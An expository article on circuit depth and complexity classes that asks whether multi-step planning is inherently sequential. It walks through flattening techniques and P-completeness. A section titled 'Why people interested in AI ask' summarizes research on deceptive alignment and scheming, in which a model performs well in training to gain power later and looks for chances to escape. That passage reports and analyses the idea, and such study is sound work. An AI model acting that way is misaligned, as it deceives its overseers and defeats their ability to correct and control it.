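# Inherently sequential problems and the circuit depth cost of multi-step planning

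## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Circuit depth measures how long a computation takes when any number of its parts can run at once. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they need, uses depth to separate work that many processors can share from work whose steps seem to have to be done in order. Multi-step planning, the search for a series of actions that reaches a goal, seems impossible to share because each action starts from the situation the last one left. It is a separate question whether anyone can prove this and how much depth each additional step of a plan would require.

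A clerk wants to open a safe. The code is in a locked desk, and the key to the desk hangs in the porter's lodge, which the clerk has a pass to enter. The plan has five steps: enter the lodge, take the key, unlock the desk, read the code, and open the safe. If a notebook lists what is needed to get at each object in the building, the clerk can find this plan by working backwards from the safe, but each lookup depends on the answer to the previous one. A machine built from logic gates could copy this method with five stages of circuitry in sequence. It could also work on every entry in the notebook at once, including the many that turn out not to matter. It is therefore not obvious that the machine needs five stages for this plan, or five hundred stages for a plan of five hundred steps.

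### Circuits

A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates that computes an output from a fixed number of input bits. Its size is the number of gates, which represents the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which represents the time the computation takes if every gate acts as soon as its inputs are ready.

Fan-in is the number of inputs a gate may take. A single AND gate with unbounded fan-in can combine 1,000 bits, but if fan-in is bounded at two, combining them takes a tree of gates ten levels deep, because each level can at best halve the number of values left. For the same reason, any circuit with fan-in two that computes a function depending on all n of its input bits has depth at least log₂ n, however large the circuit is.

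A formula is a circuit in which the output of each gate goes to only one place, so the circuit must compute a result twice to use it twice. A circuit of depth d and fan-in two unfolds into a formula of at most 2^d − 1 gates.

A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem in general takes a circuit family, with one circuit for each input length n. A statement such as "the depth grows like log n" describes a family. The family is uniform if one simple program can print the circuit for any n. In a non-uniform family, the circuits for different lengths need not have anything in common, so each may contain helpful facts about its own input length that no program could find quickly. A proof that no non-uniform family can do something is therefore stronger than the same proof for uniform families. It is also arguably more relevant to neural networks, whose weights come from training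 rather than from a short program.

### The complexity classes

P is the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input length. It contains several smaller classes defined by circuit depth.

| Class | Circuits it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Polynomial size, constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates of unbounded fan-in | Adding two n-bit numbers |
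| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two n-bit numbers |
| NC1 | Polynomial size, depth of order log n, fan-in two | Working out the value of a Boolean formula |
| NC2 | Polynomial size, depth of order log² n, fan-in two | Computing the determinant of a matrix of whole numbers |
| NC | Polynomial size, depth of order log^k n for some fixed k, fan-in two | Pairing off all the points of a planar graph, each with a neighbour |
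| P | Polynomial size, any depth, uniform | Working out the output of a given circuit on a given input |

Depth of order log^k n is called polylogarithmic. NC is also the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic time (*Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees*, 2026), which is why it serves as the formal version of "parallelizes well". The circuit value problem, in the last row, is P-complete, so an NC algorithm for it would put all of P in NC.

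The known inclusions are AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ NC2 ⊆ NC ⊆ P. The first is strict because of parity, the problem of deciding whether an n-bit input has an odd number of ones. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth d need size about 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) to compute parity, a bound that *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes as optimal. With majority gates, constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can compute it.

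Nobody has proved that any of the other inclusions is strict. As far as anyone has proved, constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve every problem in P. AI systems settled many open questions in complexity theory during the autumn of 2026, so a claim that a question is still open needs a date. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results that an internal OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, lists no separation of TC0, NC1, NC or P. On 24 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits.

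On the same day, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, why that result does not carry over to logic gates. The Boolean analogue would concern #P, the class of functions that count the solutions of a problem whose solutions are quick to check. It would place #P beyond non-uniform circuits of polynomial size and depth of order log² n, which is still unproved. Every problem in P is a special case of such counting, with a count of zero or one, so nobody has shown that P needs more than log² n depth on non-uniform circuits either.

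Experts disagree about how long this will last. On 25 November, Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close. Eight days later, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the problem still had no good approach and that a proof was unlikely within a lifetime. P versus NC is a different question, but both need techniques that can handle unrestricted Boolean circuits.

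A problem is inherently sequential if it is in P but not in NC. The two classes might be equal, in which case no such problem exists. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem "inherently serial" if it cannot be solved by circuits of polynomial width and polylogarithmic depth made of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate can be replaced by a fan-in-two circuit of logarithmic depth, so the two definitions agree within P. The paper assumes that such problems exist and describes this assumption as widely held.

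### Planning problems

A planning problem consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that fixes where each action leads from each state, a starting state, a set of goal states, and a horizon T, the maximum number of steps in the plan. The basic question is whether some sequence of at most T actions leads from the start to a goal. In other versions, the planner must find the plan itself or only its first action. In a Markov decision process, actions have random outcomes and the planner tries to maximize expected reward.

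Five yes-or-no facts describe the clerk's situation at any moment: whether the clerk is in the lodge, has the key in hand and knows the code, and whether the desk and the safe are open. That makes 2⁵ = 32 states. An explicit planning problem lists every state in its input, for example as a table with one bit for each ordered pair of states, showing whether some action leads from the first to the second. For the safe, this table has 1,024 bits. A succinct planning problem describes the states by variables, so its input is only the five facts and five rules such as "with the key in hand, the clerk can open the desk". With 50 variables, the rules may still fit on a page, while an explicit list would contain about 10¹⁵ states.

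The form of the input also limits the horizon T. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so in an explicit problem T never needs to exceed the number of states, which is at most polynomial in the length of the input. In a succinct problem, the shortest plan can be exponentially longer than the input.

For an explicit problem, a circuit can search for a plan backwards from the goal. It starts with the set of goal states. In each round, it computes the set of all states from which some action leads into the current set, counting "do nothing" as an action. After T rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the goal can be reached in at most T steps. For each state, a round uses a row of AND gates followed by an OR. With unbounded fan-in, each round takes two levels, so the circuit has depth 2T. With fan-in two and N states, the OR becomes a tree, and the total depth is T(1 +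 log₂ N). For the safe, these depths are 10 and 30.

The depth of this circuit grows in proportion to T, but a different circuit for the same problem might be much shallower.

### Why people interested in AI ask

Some of the interest in this question comes from arguments about computational cost. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimization for when a trained model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimizer. One form that worried them is deceptive alignment, in which the model pursues its training objective only as a means to some other end. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a closely related possibility called scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

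Carlsmith finds scheming disturbingly plausible but also gives reasons for comfort. One is that a schemer must do extra reasoning that other models can skip. It has to work out that performing well in training serves its long-term goal, and it has to look out for chances to escape. In a section on speed, Carlsmith calls this the main argument against schemers that is based on what the finished model is like rather than on the path that training took. Developers might be able to make the extra reasoning a bigger disadvantage, for instance by putting models under more time pressure. Carlsmith also allows that the disadvantage could be too small to matter beside everything else that shapes a model in training.

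The argument works the same way whether the extra computation takes the form of size or depth, but the distinction matters for a theorem. Extra size increases the total amount of computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, though, so it cannot solve a problem in a single pass if the problem needs more depth than those layers supply. If reasoning towards distant goals provably needed depth that grew with the distance, there would be a hard limit on what a given network could plan in one pass, in addition to whatever pressure training applies.

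### The argument in three premises

An argument for such a limit would need three premises.

1. Reasoning over T steps towards a goal poses a problem made of T dependent steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.
2. Such a problem needs depth that grows with T, at any feasible size.
3. The network must solve the problem afresh on each input.

If all three hold, a network of fixed depth can plan only a limited number of steps ahead in a single pass. To plan further, it would need more layers or a way to run more serial steps, such as a chain of thought (text that a language model writes before its answer and reads back).

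This form of the argument is a reconstruction, and none of the works named above states all of it. Liu and colleagues come closest to the first two premises. They hypothesize that progress in reasoning, decision making and modelling dynamic systems requires more serial computation, and that more parallel computation alone will not be enough.

The first premise concerns which problem a planner faces. Actions taken one after another may still be easy to choose independently, as with a day of unrelated errands. Liu and colleagues make a similar point with Sudoku. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled separately, whereas each blank in a hard one depends on the others, even if the total work is the same. They also caution that their claims concern the worst case. A parallel algorithm may handle most instances that occur in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

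The second premise is a claim about every possible circuit, and it is the one that complexity theory can test. It would be false without the words "at any feasible size", because every yes-or-no function has a circuit with one layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate, not counting NOT gates at the inputs. This circuit has one AND gate for each input on which the answer is yes, which could mean up to 2^1024 gates for the 1,024-bit table in the clerk's problem. By convention, "feasible" means polynomial in the input length. Liu and colleagues also set aside shallow networks of exponential width as intractable in both memory and computation.

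Any claim about how much computation planning needs at run time depends on the third premise. A trained network might already hold the result of some planning in its weights, just as a clerk who has opened the same safe every morning for a year does not consult the notebook.

### Three meanings of "grows with T"

The weakest reading of the second premise is that depth grows at all, so that no fixed depth suffices for every T. This is almost trivially true for circuits of fan-in two, because the input of a planning problem usually gets longer with the horizon, and a circuit needs at least log₂ n levels to use all n input bits. With unbounded fan-in the claim is not trivial, and whether it holds can depend on which gates are allowed. For example, suppose a lamp starts off and each of T bits says whether to flip its switch. Deciding whether the lamp ends up on is the parity problem, and someone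 who works through the list in order takes T dependent steps. Polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need depth of order log T / log log T to solve it, but a fixed depth is enough if majority gates are also allowed.

A stronger reading is that depth grows faster than polylogarithmically. A problem in P whose depth grows this way is inherently sequential. The lamp problem is not, because a fan-in-two circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after about log₂ T rounds.

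On the strongest reading, depth grows in proportion to T, as it does in the circuit that reads the plan backwards. A proof that P and NC differ would not establish this for any planning problem, because a problem could lie outside NC and need only depth √T, which is about a thousand levels for a plan of a million steps.

The difference between the readings is large for a network with a fixed number of layers. If the required depth is log₂ T, each additional level doubles the number of steps the network can plan, and 100 levels would cover more steps than any planner could use. If the depth is proportional to T, each additional level adds a fixed number of steps. All three readings describe what happens as T increases without limit, so they can be misleading for short plans. For a plan of 100 steps, log₂² T is about 44 and √T is 10, so the "polylogarithmic" depth is the greater of the two,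 and it remains greater until T reaches 65,536.

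## How a larger circuit can flatten a sequence of steps

A circuit of unlimited size needs little depth, as the circuit with a separate AND gate for each yes answer showed. Such a circuit is a lookup table with up to 2^n entries for n input bits. If fan-in is limited to two, its gates become trees of two-input gates and its depth is about n + log₂ n + 1. Gál and Jang's *The Size and Depth of Layered Boolean Circuits* cites a construction by McColl and Paterson that computes any function of n bits in at most n + 1 levels.

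Suppose a succinct planning problem has 50 variables and rules that fill 10,000 bits. If the rules make the variables behave like a binary counter, the shortest plan can have about 10¹⁵ steps. A circuit of depth 10,001 can still decide whether a plan exists if it is allowed roughly 2^10,000 gates.

A table of every possible input is out of reach, but a table of every possible state is often affordable.

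### Doubling the length of a step

In an explicit planning problem with N states, let M be the table that has a 1 in row i and column j if some action leads from state i to state j. "Do nothing" counts as an action, so M covers all journeys of at most one step. To check whether j can be reached from i in at most two steps, a circuit can try every halfway state k. For each k, an AND gate checks that M has a 1 both for i to k and for k to j, and an OR gate then combines the N results. Doing this for every pair of states at once gives a table, M², that covers all journeys of at most two steps.

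Applying the same circuitry to M² gives M⁴, because a path of four steps is two paths of two steps that meet at a halfway state. Each round of this repeated squaring doubles the number of steps covered, so log₂ T rounds cover T steps.

For the clerk's 32 states and five steps, the circuit squares M twice to get M⁴, then multiplies by M once more. Each of the three products takes one level of AND gates and five levels of OR gates, for a total of 18 levels, compared with 30 for the backward search from the safe. The number of AND gates rises from 5,120 to 98,304. Most of the extra gates compute paths between pairs of states that are irrelevant to the clerk's plan.

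Squaring reduces depth much more for long plans. The table below compares it with the step-by-step method for T = 1,024 and fan-in two. The step-by-step method uses N² AND gates per step, and squaring uses N³ per round. Including the OR gates roughly doubles these sizes.

| Number of states | Method | Levels | AND gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One step at a time | 11,264 | 1 billion |
| 1,000 | Repeated squaring | 110 | 10 billion |
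| 2³⁰ (a 30-bit state) | One step at a time | 31,744 | about 10²¹ |
| 2³⁰ (a 30-bit state) | Repeated squaring | 310 | about 10²⁸ |

With 1,000 states, using ten times as many gates makes the circuit about a hundred times shallower. A shortest plan over 1,000 states has at most 999 steps, so the same 110 levels are also enough to determine whether any plan exists. *Arithmetic circuits* (2010) gives the corresponding counts for circuits that add and multiply numbers. For a graph with m nodes and paths of length up to δ, these circuits need m³⌈log₂ δ⌉ multiplications and 2⌈log₂ δ⌉ levels, if addition gates have unbounded fan-in. In this example, that is 10 billion multiplications in 20 levels.

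The number of gates needed to flatten a sequence of steps depends more on the size of the state than on the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps adds one squaring, which for 1,000 states takes 11 levels and a billion AND gates. Adding one bit to the state doubles N, which multiplies the AND gates in every squaring by eight. With a 30-bit state, a single squaring takes about 10²⁷ AND gates.

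The contrast is even sharper when the circuit only has to follow a fixed rule, with no choices to make. Suppose 300 gates can compute the next 30-bit state from the current one. Chaining 1,024 copies of them takes about 300,000 gates, whereas a table of each state's successor holds 32 billion bits before any squaring.

*Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) found a similar tradeoff between depth and size in machine learning. It covers networks of sums and products that represent a probability distribution over n variables, linked through a hidden state with h possible values. Flattening such a network to depth of order log n raises its size from order nh² to order nh³. The size therefore grows by a factor of about h, whatever the number of variables, which is manageable for a hidden state with four values but prohibitive for one with a billion.

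### Cheaper squaring

A circuit can square a table of bits by treating the bits as whole numbers, multiplying the table by itself as a matrix, and replacing every positive entry of the result with 1. Faster matrix multiplication therefore lets a circuit flatten a sequence of steps with fewer operations. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that multiplies two n × n matrices of complex numbers in about n^2.25 operations, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported. The previous best exponent was about 2.371. Later that month, Shpilka (2026) wrote up the method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

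OpenAI then reported a proof in November that the exponent 9/4 is optimal. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, any arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. Computational Complexity noted on 29 November that nobody has a corresponding lower bound for Boolean circuits, so an algorithm that uses tables of bits might still be faster.

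The 30-bit case remains impractical even with these improvements. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent reduces one squaring from 10²⁷ operations to about 2 × 10²⁰. A faster Boolean method could not go far below 10¹⁸, because it has to produce a table with that many entries. Maier also expects the result to have no effect on practical computing, since it describes how operation counts grow for very large matrices.

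Depth is harder to improve. *Depth Hierarchies for Symmetric Algebraic Circuits* (2026) studies circuits whose wiring stays the same when the nodes of a graph are renumbered, so they treat all states alike. A circuit's orbit size is the largest number of gates that renumbering can turn into one another. Circuits of orbit size n³ can sum over all walks along a path of d nodes in at most 2⌈log₂ d⌉ + 3 levels. Any such symmetric circuit with polynomial orbit size needs depth of order log d, so repeatedly halving the walk gives the best possible depth up to a constant factor.

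### When many states have a short description

A circuit can sometimes flatten a sequence of steps even when the number of states is large. Suppose a row of 30 lamps changes at every step, and the new setting of each lamp is the parity of some fixed selection of the old ones. The row has 2³⁰ possible settings, but a 30 × 30 table of bits describes the step completely. Two successive steps have a combined effect of the same kind, and squaring the table as a matrix gives the 30 × 30 table that describes it. Each squaring takes 27,000 AND gates, and ten successive squarings give the table for 1,024 steps.

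The size of the flattened circuit therefore depends on how much information is needed to describe the combined effect of many steps. This description may be a full table of states for an arbitrary rule, but it can stay small if the rule has enough structure.

Circuit depth can also be bounded in terms of a machine's memory. A machine with m bits of memory has about 2^m configurations. If these are treated as states, a circuit needs about m squarings, each of depth of order m, so its depth is of order m². Gál and Jang credit this relation between memory and depth to Borodin. If m is of order log n, the number of configurations is polynomial in n, and so is the size of the circuit. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the result as NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ NC2, for uniform NC1. L is the class of problems solvable with memory of order log n, and NL is the class solvable with that much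 memory when the machine may also guess. Explicit planning is in NL, and therefore in NC2, because a machine can guess a plan one action at a time and remember only the current state and a step counter.

### Cutting a formula in the middle

Repeated squaring tries every state a computation could be in at its halfway point. In a formula, each gate sends its output to only one place, so cutting the computation at a single wire leaves just two cases to try.

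The construction picks a gate g with between one third and two thirds of the formula's inputs beneath it. The new circuit evaluates three pieces in parallel: the part beneath g, the rest of the formula with 0 in place of g, and the rest with 1 in place of g. A couple of extra gates then use the value of g to select the right case. Each piece has at most two thirds of the original inputs, and the construction splits each one in the same way until no piece can be split further. *Revisiting Tree Canonization using polynomials* (2024) uses this recursion for formulas made of additions and multiplications.

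With these cuts, any function that has a formula of size L can be computed by a circuit of depth at most 1 + 2 log_{3/2} L, according to the version of Spira's theorem in lecture notes from the University of Washington. Any formula with a million inputs can therefore be rewritten as a circuit with at most 69 levels, even if its longest chain has hundreds of thousands of gates.

Brent extended the theorem to arithmetic. Since the formula uses the value α of the cut gate only once, its final value is β₀ + β₁α, and a circuit can compute both β₀ and β₁ without waiting for α. Horner's rule, for example, evaluates a polynomial as a₀ + x(a₁ + x(a₂ + …)), which takes 2,000 operations in strict sequence for degree 1,000. *Méthodes Matricielles Introduction à la Complexité Algébrique* (2016), a French textbook, bounds the depth by 3.42 log₂(τ + 1) for an expression with τ operations, which is 37 levels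 for this polynomial.

Flattening an expression into a circuit multiplies its size by at most a constant. *A universal tree balancing theorem* (2017) gives Spira's result as a circuit of depth O(log n) and size O(n) for an expression of size n. The size grows more if the flat version must itself be a formula, which cannot reuse intermediate results. For a formula with L inputs, *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2024) gives possible depths of about 4.2 log₂ L at size L², 6.2 log₂ L at size L^1.5, and 18.7 log₂ L at size L^1.25.

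### Circuits and machines in general

A general circuit can use one result in many places, so a cut through the middle can cross many wires. If the cut crosses w wires, there are 2^w cases to try. Gál and Jang think Spira's bound is unlikely to hold for all circuits, because P would then equal NC1.

A far weaker bound holds for all circuits. Valiant and Paterson proved in *Circuit Size is Nonlinear in Depth* (1975) that every function with a circuit of size s also has one of depth O(s/log s). Dymond and Tompa found another proof in 1985 and extended the idea to machines. In the version cited by *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), an alternating machine can do a t-step computation in O(t/log t) steps. Such a machine can branch at each step and combine the branches with AND or OR.

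Dymond and Tompa's proof for circuits uses a game between two players on the wiring diagram. The challenger starts by disputing the value of the output gate. The pebbler replies by placing pebbles on some gates, asserting a value for each, and the challenger either disputes one of these values or keeps disputing the same gate as before. The pebbler wins when every gate that feeds the disputed gate has a pebble, because the disputed gate's value then follows directly. If t pebbles always suffice, a circuit of depth 2t + 1 can compute the function by covering every possible assertion and challenge. On a circuit with s gates, the pebbler can always win with O(s/log s) pebbles.

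This theorem offers little for planning. It does not guarantee a circuit of feasible size, because a tree of depth 2t + 1 may have about 2^(2t+1) gates. Even its depth bound improves on McColl and Paterson's n + 1 levels only when s grows more slowly than n log n, as Gál and Jang point out.

Gál and Jang prove a better depth bound for synchronous circuits, in which all paths from the inputs to a given gate have the same length. The gates therefore fall into levels, and each level depends only on the one before it. A step-by-step simulation of a planning problem can take this form. In a circuit of size s, call a level narrow if it has at most √s gates and wide otherwise, and find the first narrow level after the inputs. Every level before it is wide, and the circuit has room for at most √s wide levels. Everything after it is a function of at most √s bits, which a lookup table can compute in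 depth of order √s. The resulting circuit has depth O(√s), though the table may have about 2^√s entries.

The general depth bound of s/log s is half a century old, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists no improvement on it as of 7 October 2026. Bounds on memory have improved much faster. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* showed that a computation of t steps needs only O(√(t log t)) bits of memory, and *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (2025) proved that a circuit of size s can be evaluated with O(√(s log s)) bits. These results do not make circuits shallower, because Borodin's conversion from memory to depth squares the memory bound. That gives depth s log s, and the original circuit already has depth at most s.

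### Polynomials of low degree

Algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, can be flattened much more. In 1983 Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff showed how to convert a circuit of size s that computes a polynomial of degree d into one of depth O(log s · log d). In the version given in *Arithmetic circuits*, the new circuit has size O(s³ log s · log d). *Polynomial-Time PIT from (Almost) Necessary Assumptions* (2025) shows that the conversion also preserves uniformity, so if a simple program can print the deep circuits, another can print the shallow ones.

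The degree plays the role that halfway states play in repeated squaring. It falls from d to 1 as we follow the multiplications down from the output, and it crosses d/2 at some gates. The conversion writes the output as a sum over these gates. Each term is a product of a few polynomials of degree at most about d/2, and the circuit can compute all of these polynomials in parallel. Repeating this step for log₂ d rounds reduces the degree to 1. Each round adds at most about s terms, which takes depth of order log s.

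A bound on degree is essential because each level of multiplication can at most double the degree. A circuit that squares a number k times, reaching degree 2^k, therefore needs at least k levels of multiplication. In a Boolean circuit, AND gates act as multiplications, so the degree can grow exponentially in the same way. Because x² = x when x is 0 or 1, a Boolean function of n inputs can also be written as a polynomial of degree at most n, but the circuit for that polynomial may be exponentially large, so the theorem does not show that P is contained in NC.

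A circuit can also be flattened to a constant number of levels, but its size then grows more. *Improved bounds for reduction to depth 4 and depth 3* (2013) reduces an algebraic circuit of size s and degree d to one of depth 4 and size 2^O(√(d log(ds) log n)). If s is polynomial in n and d is n, this is roughly 2^(√n log n), which is more than any polynomial but far less than 2^n. For Boolean circuits, lecture notes from Northeastern University present Valiant's 1977 theorem that a circuit of size proportional to n and depth proportional to log n has an equivalent unbounded fan-in circuit of depth 3 and size 2^O(n/log log n).

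### Computations that only look serial

Addition as taught in school works from right to left because each column may need a carry from the column before. The leftmost bit of a 64-bit sum can depend on a carry that started 63 places away. But a column can affect a carry in only three ways. If both its bits are 0, it stops any carry. If both are 1, it produces a carry whether or not one comes in. If they differ, it passes on a carry only if one comes in.

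Two neighbouring columns together also do one of these three things. If the left column passes the carry on, the pair behaves like the right column, and otherwise it behaves like the left one. A circuit can therefore combine columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so six rounds cover 64 columns. This method, called carry-lookahead addition, composes steps in the same way as repeated squaring, with a table so small that it needs almost no circuitry.

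Addition needs the carry into every column, not just the last one. The general task is to compute all the prefix sums x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and so on. In the first round, each position adds the value one place back. In later rounds, it adds the result from two places back, then four, then eight, and so on. For 1,024 numbers, this takes ten rounds and 9,217 additions, compared with 1,023 additions done one after another. Another arrangement needs only about 2,000 additions but takes nearly 20 rounds.

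The method works for any operation whose grouping does not matter, as with (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Combining steps by carrying out one after another always has this property. A circuit can therefore find every intermediate state of a T-step sequence in about log₂ T rounds, provided the actions are already fixed and the descriptions of combined steps stay short.

A shallow circuit can also compute the determinant of a matrix, although Gaussian elimination clears one column at a time and each stage uses numbers produced by the previous one. Csanky found a parallel method in 1976. The powers A, A², …, Aⁿ are prefix products, so a circuit can compute them all in parallel. The sums of their diagonals give a system of linear equations, which a shallow circuit can solve to find the determinant. Csanky's method divides by whole numbers up to n, which fails in some number systems. Berkowitz's algorithm,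 as Computational Complexity explains, uses only additions and multiplications. The determinant has degree n, so the 1983 conversion applies and gives a circuit of depth O(log² n) and polynomial size.

Each of these problems looked sequential because of the particular algorithm used to solve it. Elimination has n dependent stages, but another method can compute the same function without them.

### Finite automata and Barrington's theorem

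A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time and changes state according to a fixed rule. Each symbol can be represented by a small table that lists the next state for each current state. A circuit can combine neighbouring tables in pairs, reducing a million tables to one in 20 rounds, each of constant depth. Any finite automaton can therefore be simulated in NC1, even though it reads its input one symbol at a time.

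Whether constant depth is enough depends on how the tables combine. Consider a counter on a ring of five squares, numbered 0 to 4. The symbol 0 moves it forward one square, wrapping from square 4 to square 0. The symbol 1 also moves it forward from squares 0, 1 and 2, but sends it from square 3 to square 0 and leaves it on square 4. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) uses an automaton with exactly these moves and shows that deciding whether the counter ends where it began is NC1-complete. If a constant-depth circuit with majority gates could decide this, all of NC1 would be in TC0.

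The two symbols permute the five squares, and repeating and combining them can produce all 120 permutations of five objects, which form the group S5. The proof relies on a theorem, published by David Barrington in the 1980s, that finding the combined effect of a list of n permutations in S5 is NC1-complete. The same holds for every fixed group that is not solvable.

The commutator of two permutations a and b is "do a, do b, undo a, undo b". If the order of a and b does not matter, the commutator leaves everything in place. A group is solvable if repeatedly replacing it with all the combinations of its commutators eventually leaves only the permutation that moves nothing.

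Commutators can imitate AND gates. Suppose one list of permutations has the combined effect a when a bit x is 1 and no effect when x is 0, and another list does the same with b and a bit y. Applying the list for x, then the list for y, then undoing the first and then the second, produces the commutator of a and b if both bits are 1 and has no effect otherwise. In S5, a and b can be cycles through all five objects whose commutator is another such cycle, so the result can be used as an input to the next gate. For instance, the cycles 1→2→3→4→5→1 and 1→3→5→4→2→1 yield 1→3→2→5→4→1, applying the permutations from left to right.

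NOT gates need only a fixed extra permutation and a relabelling of the objects. Each level of AND gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most 4^d permutations. This length is polynomial in n when d is of order log n. *Groups with ALOGTIME-hard word problems and PSPACE-complete compressed word problems* (2019) extends the construction to certain infinite groups, in which suitable elements can be written as commutators of other suitable elements, and this can be repeated to any required depth.

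Five is the smallest number of objects for which this works. All groups of permutations of four or fewer objects are solvable, so nested commutators soon reduce to the identity and can no longer imitate gates. S5 contains A5, the group of the 60 even permutations, which *Quantum and Stochastic Branching Programs of Bounded Width* identifies as the smallest simple group in which the order of multiplication matters. A simple group has no proper normal subgroup except the trivial one, so the commutators of A5 generate all of A5, however often one repeats the process.

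The number of states alone does not determine the difficulty, since a counter that only goes round the ring of five squares is easy. *The Transformation Logics* (2023) describes the boundary by the parts that make up an automaton. Automata built only from solvable groups and flip-flops, which are memory cells that a symbol can set, reset or leave alone, stay within ACC0. This class, which lies inside TC0, allows constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that count remainders. A single non-solvable group makes the problem NC1-complete.

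Nobody has proved that the harder automata need more than constant depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) relies on the conjecture that NC1 is not contained in TC0 and describes it as its only unproved assumption. The five-square game has a known circuit with depth of order log T for T moves, but no theorem rules out a constant-depth circuit with majority gates.

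## What it means for a problem to be inherently sequential

Every method of flattening relies on some special structure, such as a small number of states or a formula that never reuses a result. Many problems in P seem to have no such structure, but nobody has proved that any of them needs more than polylogarithmic depth. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) wrote in *Limits to Parallel Computation* that they knew of no provably inherently sequential problem. By comparing problems, researchers can still prove that a particular problem is inherently sequential if any problem in P is.

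### Reductions and P-completeness

A reduction from problem A to problem B translates every input of A into an input of B with the same yes-or-no answer, so a method for solving B can also be used to solve A. If A is hard, B must be hard too, unless the translation does the hard part itself. A polynomial-time translation, for example, could solve A and then output a fixed input of B with the same answer. Comparing the depth of two problems therefore requires a translation that a shallow circuit can compute.

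Usually, the translation must be computable in logarithmic space. The machine computing it may read its n-bit input any number of times, but its working memory holds only a fixed multiple of log n bits. This is enough for a few counters and pointers, since a position in a million-bit input takes 20 bits to store. By Borodin's conversion from memory to depth, such a translation has circuits of polynomial size and depth of order log² n, so if B is in NC, A is too.

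A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every problem in P has a logarithmic-space reduction to it. An NC algorithm for a single P-complete problem would put all of P in NC. So if P and NC differ, every P-complete problem is inherently sequential.

Stephen Cook found the first P-complete problem in 1973 while studying whether polylogarithmic memory is enough to solve every problem that can be solved in polynomial time. According to Greenlaw and colleagues, the link between P-completeness and parallel computing seems to have first appeared in Goldschlager's dissertation.

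### A machine's run as a circuit

The circuit value problem is to decide whether a given circuit outputs 1 on given input bits. It is in P because an algorithm can evaluate each gate once, in order. Ladner proved in 1975 that it is P-complete by showing how to express the run of any polynomial-time machine as a circuit.

The proof uses Turing machines, the standard formal model of a sequential computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is at one cell at a time. In each step, the head reads its cell, writes a symbol there, moves at most one cell and changes its internal state, all according to a fixed rule. In t steps the head visits at most t + 1 cells, so a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each cell records the whole run.

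A small machine can solve the lamp problem (parity). The head moves right along the bits, and its state is "off" or "on", starting with "off". Reading a 1 changes the state, and reading a 0 leaves it alone. At the blank cell after the last bit, the machine writes 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off, then halts. On the bits 1, 0, 1, the run looks like this, with the state of the head shown in the cell where it stands:

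| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (off) | 0 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (on) | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 (on) | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | blank (off) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (halted) |

Because the head moves at most one cell per step, each entry depends only on the entry directly above it and that entry's two neighbours. Seven wires can represent an entry, with three for the possible symbols and four to show whether the head is absent, off, on or halted.

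The wire for "the head is here and on" should carry a 1 if the head was one cell to the left and was either off and reading a 1 or on and reading a 0. Two AND gates and an OR gate can check this. For cell 3 at time 2, the row above has the head in cell 2, on and reading a 0, so the second AND gate outputs 1 and the wire carries a 1. The other wires have similar small formulas.

The 16 entries below the top row all use copies of the same small circuit. A machine that runs for t steps needs about t² copies, so the whole circuit has polynomial size. The translator can write down the wiring by counting rows, columns and gates and doing simple arithmetic with these counts, which fits in logarithmic space. The machine answers yes exactly when the wire for the symbol 1 in the answer's cell carries a 1, so evaluating the circuit solves the original problem.

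The lamp grid has a layer for every step, although a shallower circuit can solve the lamp problem in about log₂ n rounds. Reducing the lamp problem to circuit evaluation shows that circuit evaluation is at least as hard as the lamp problem, not that the lamp problem is itself hard. The same construction works for every other problem in P, so a shallow method of evaluating all circuits would have to evaluate all of these grids in few rounds, whatever machines they came from.

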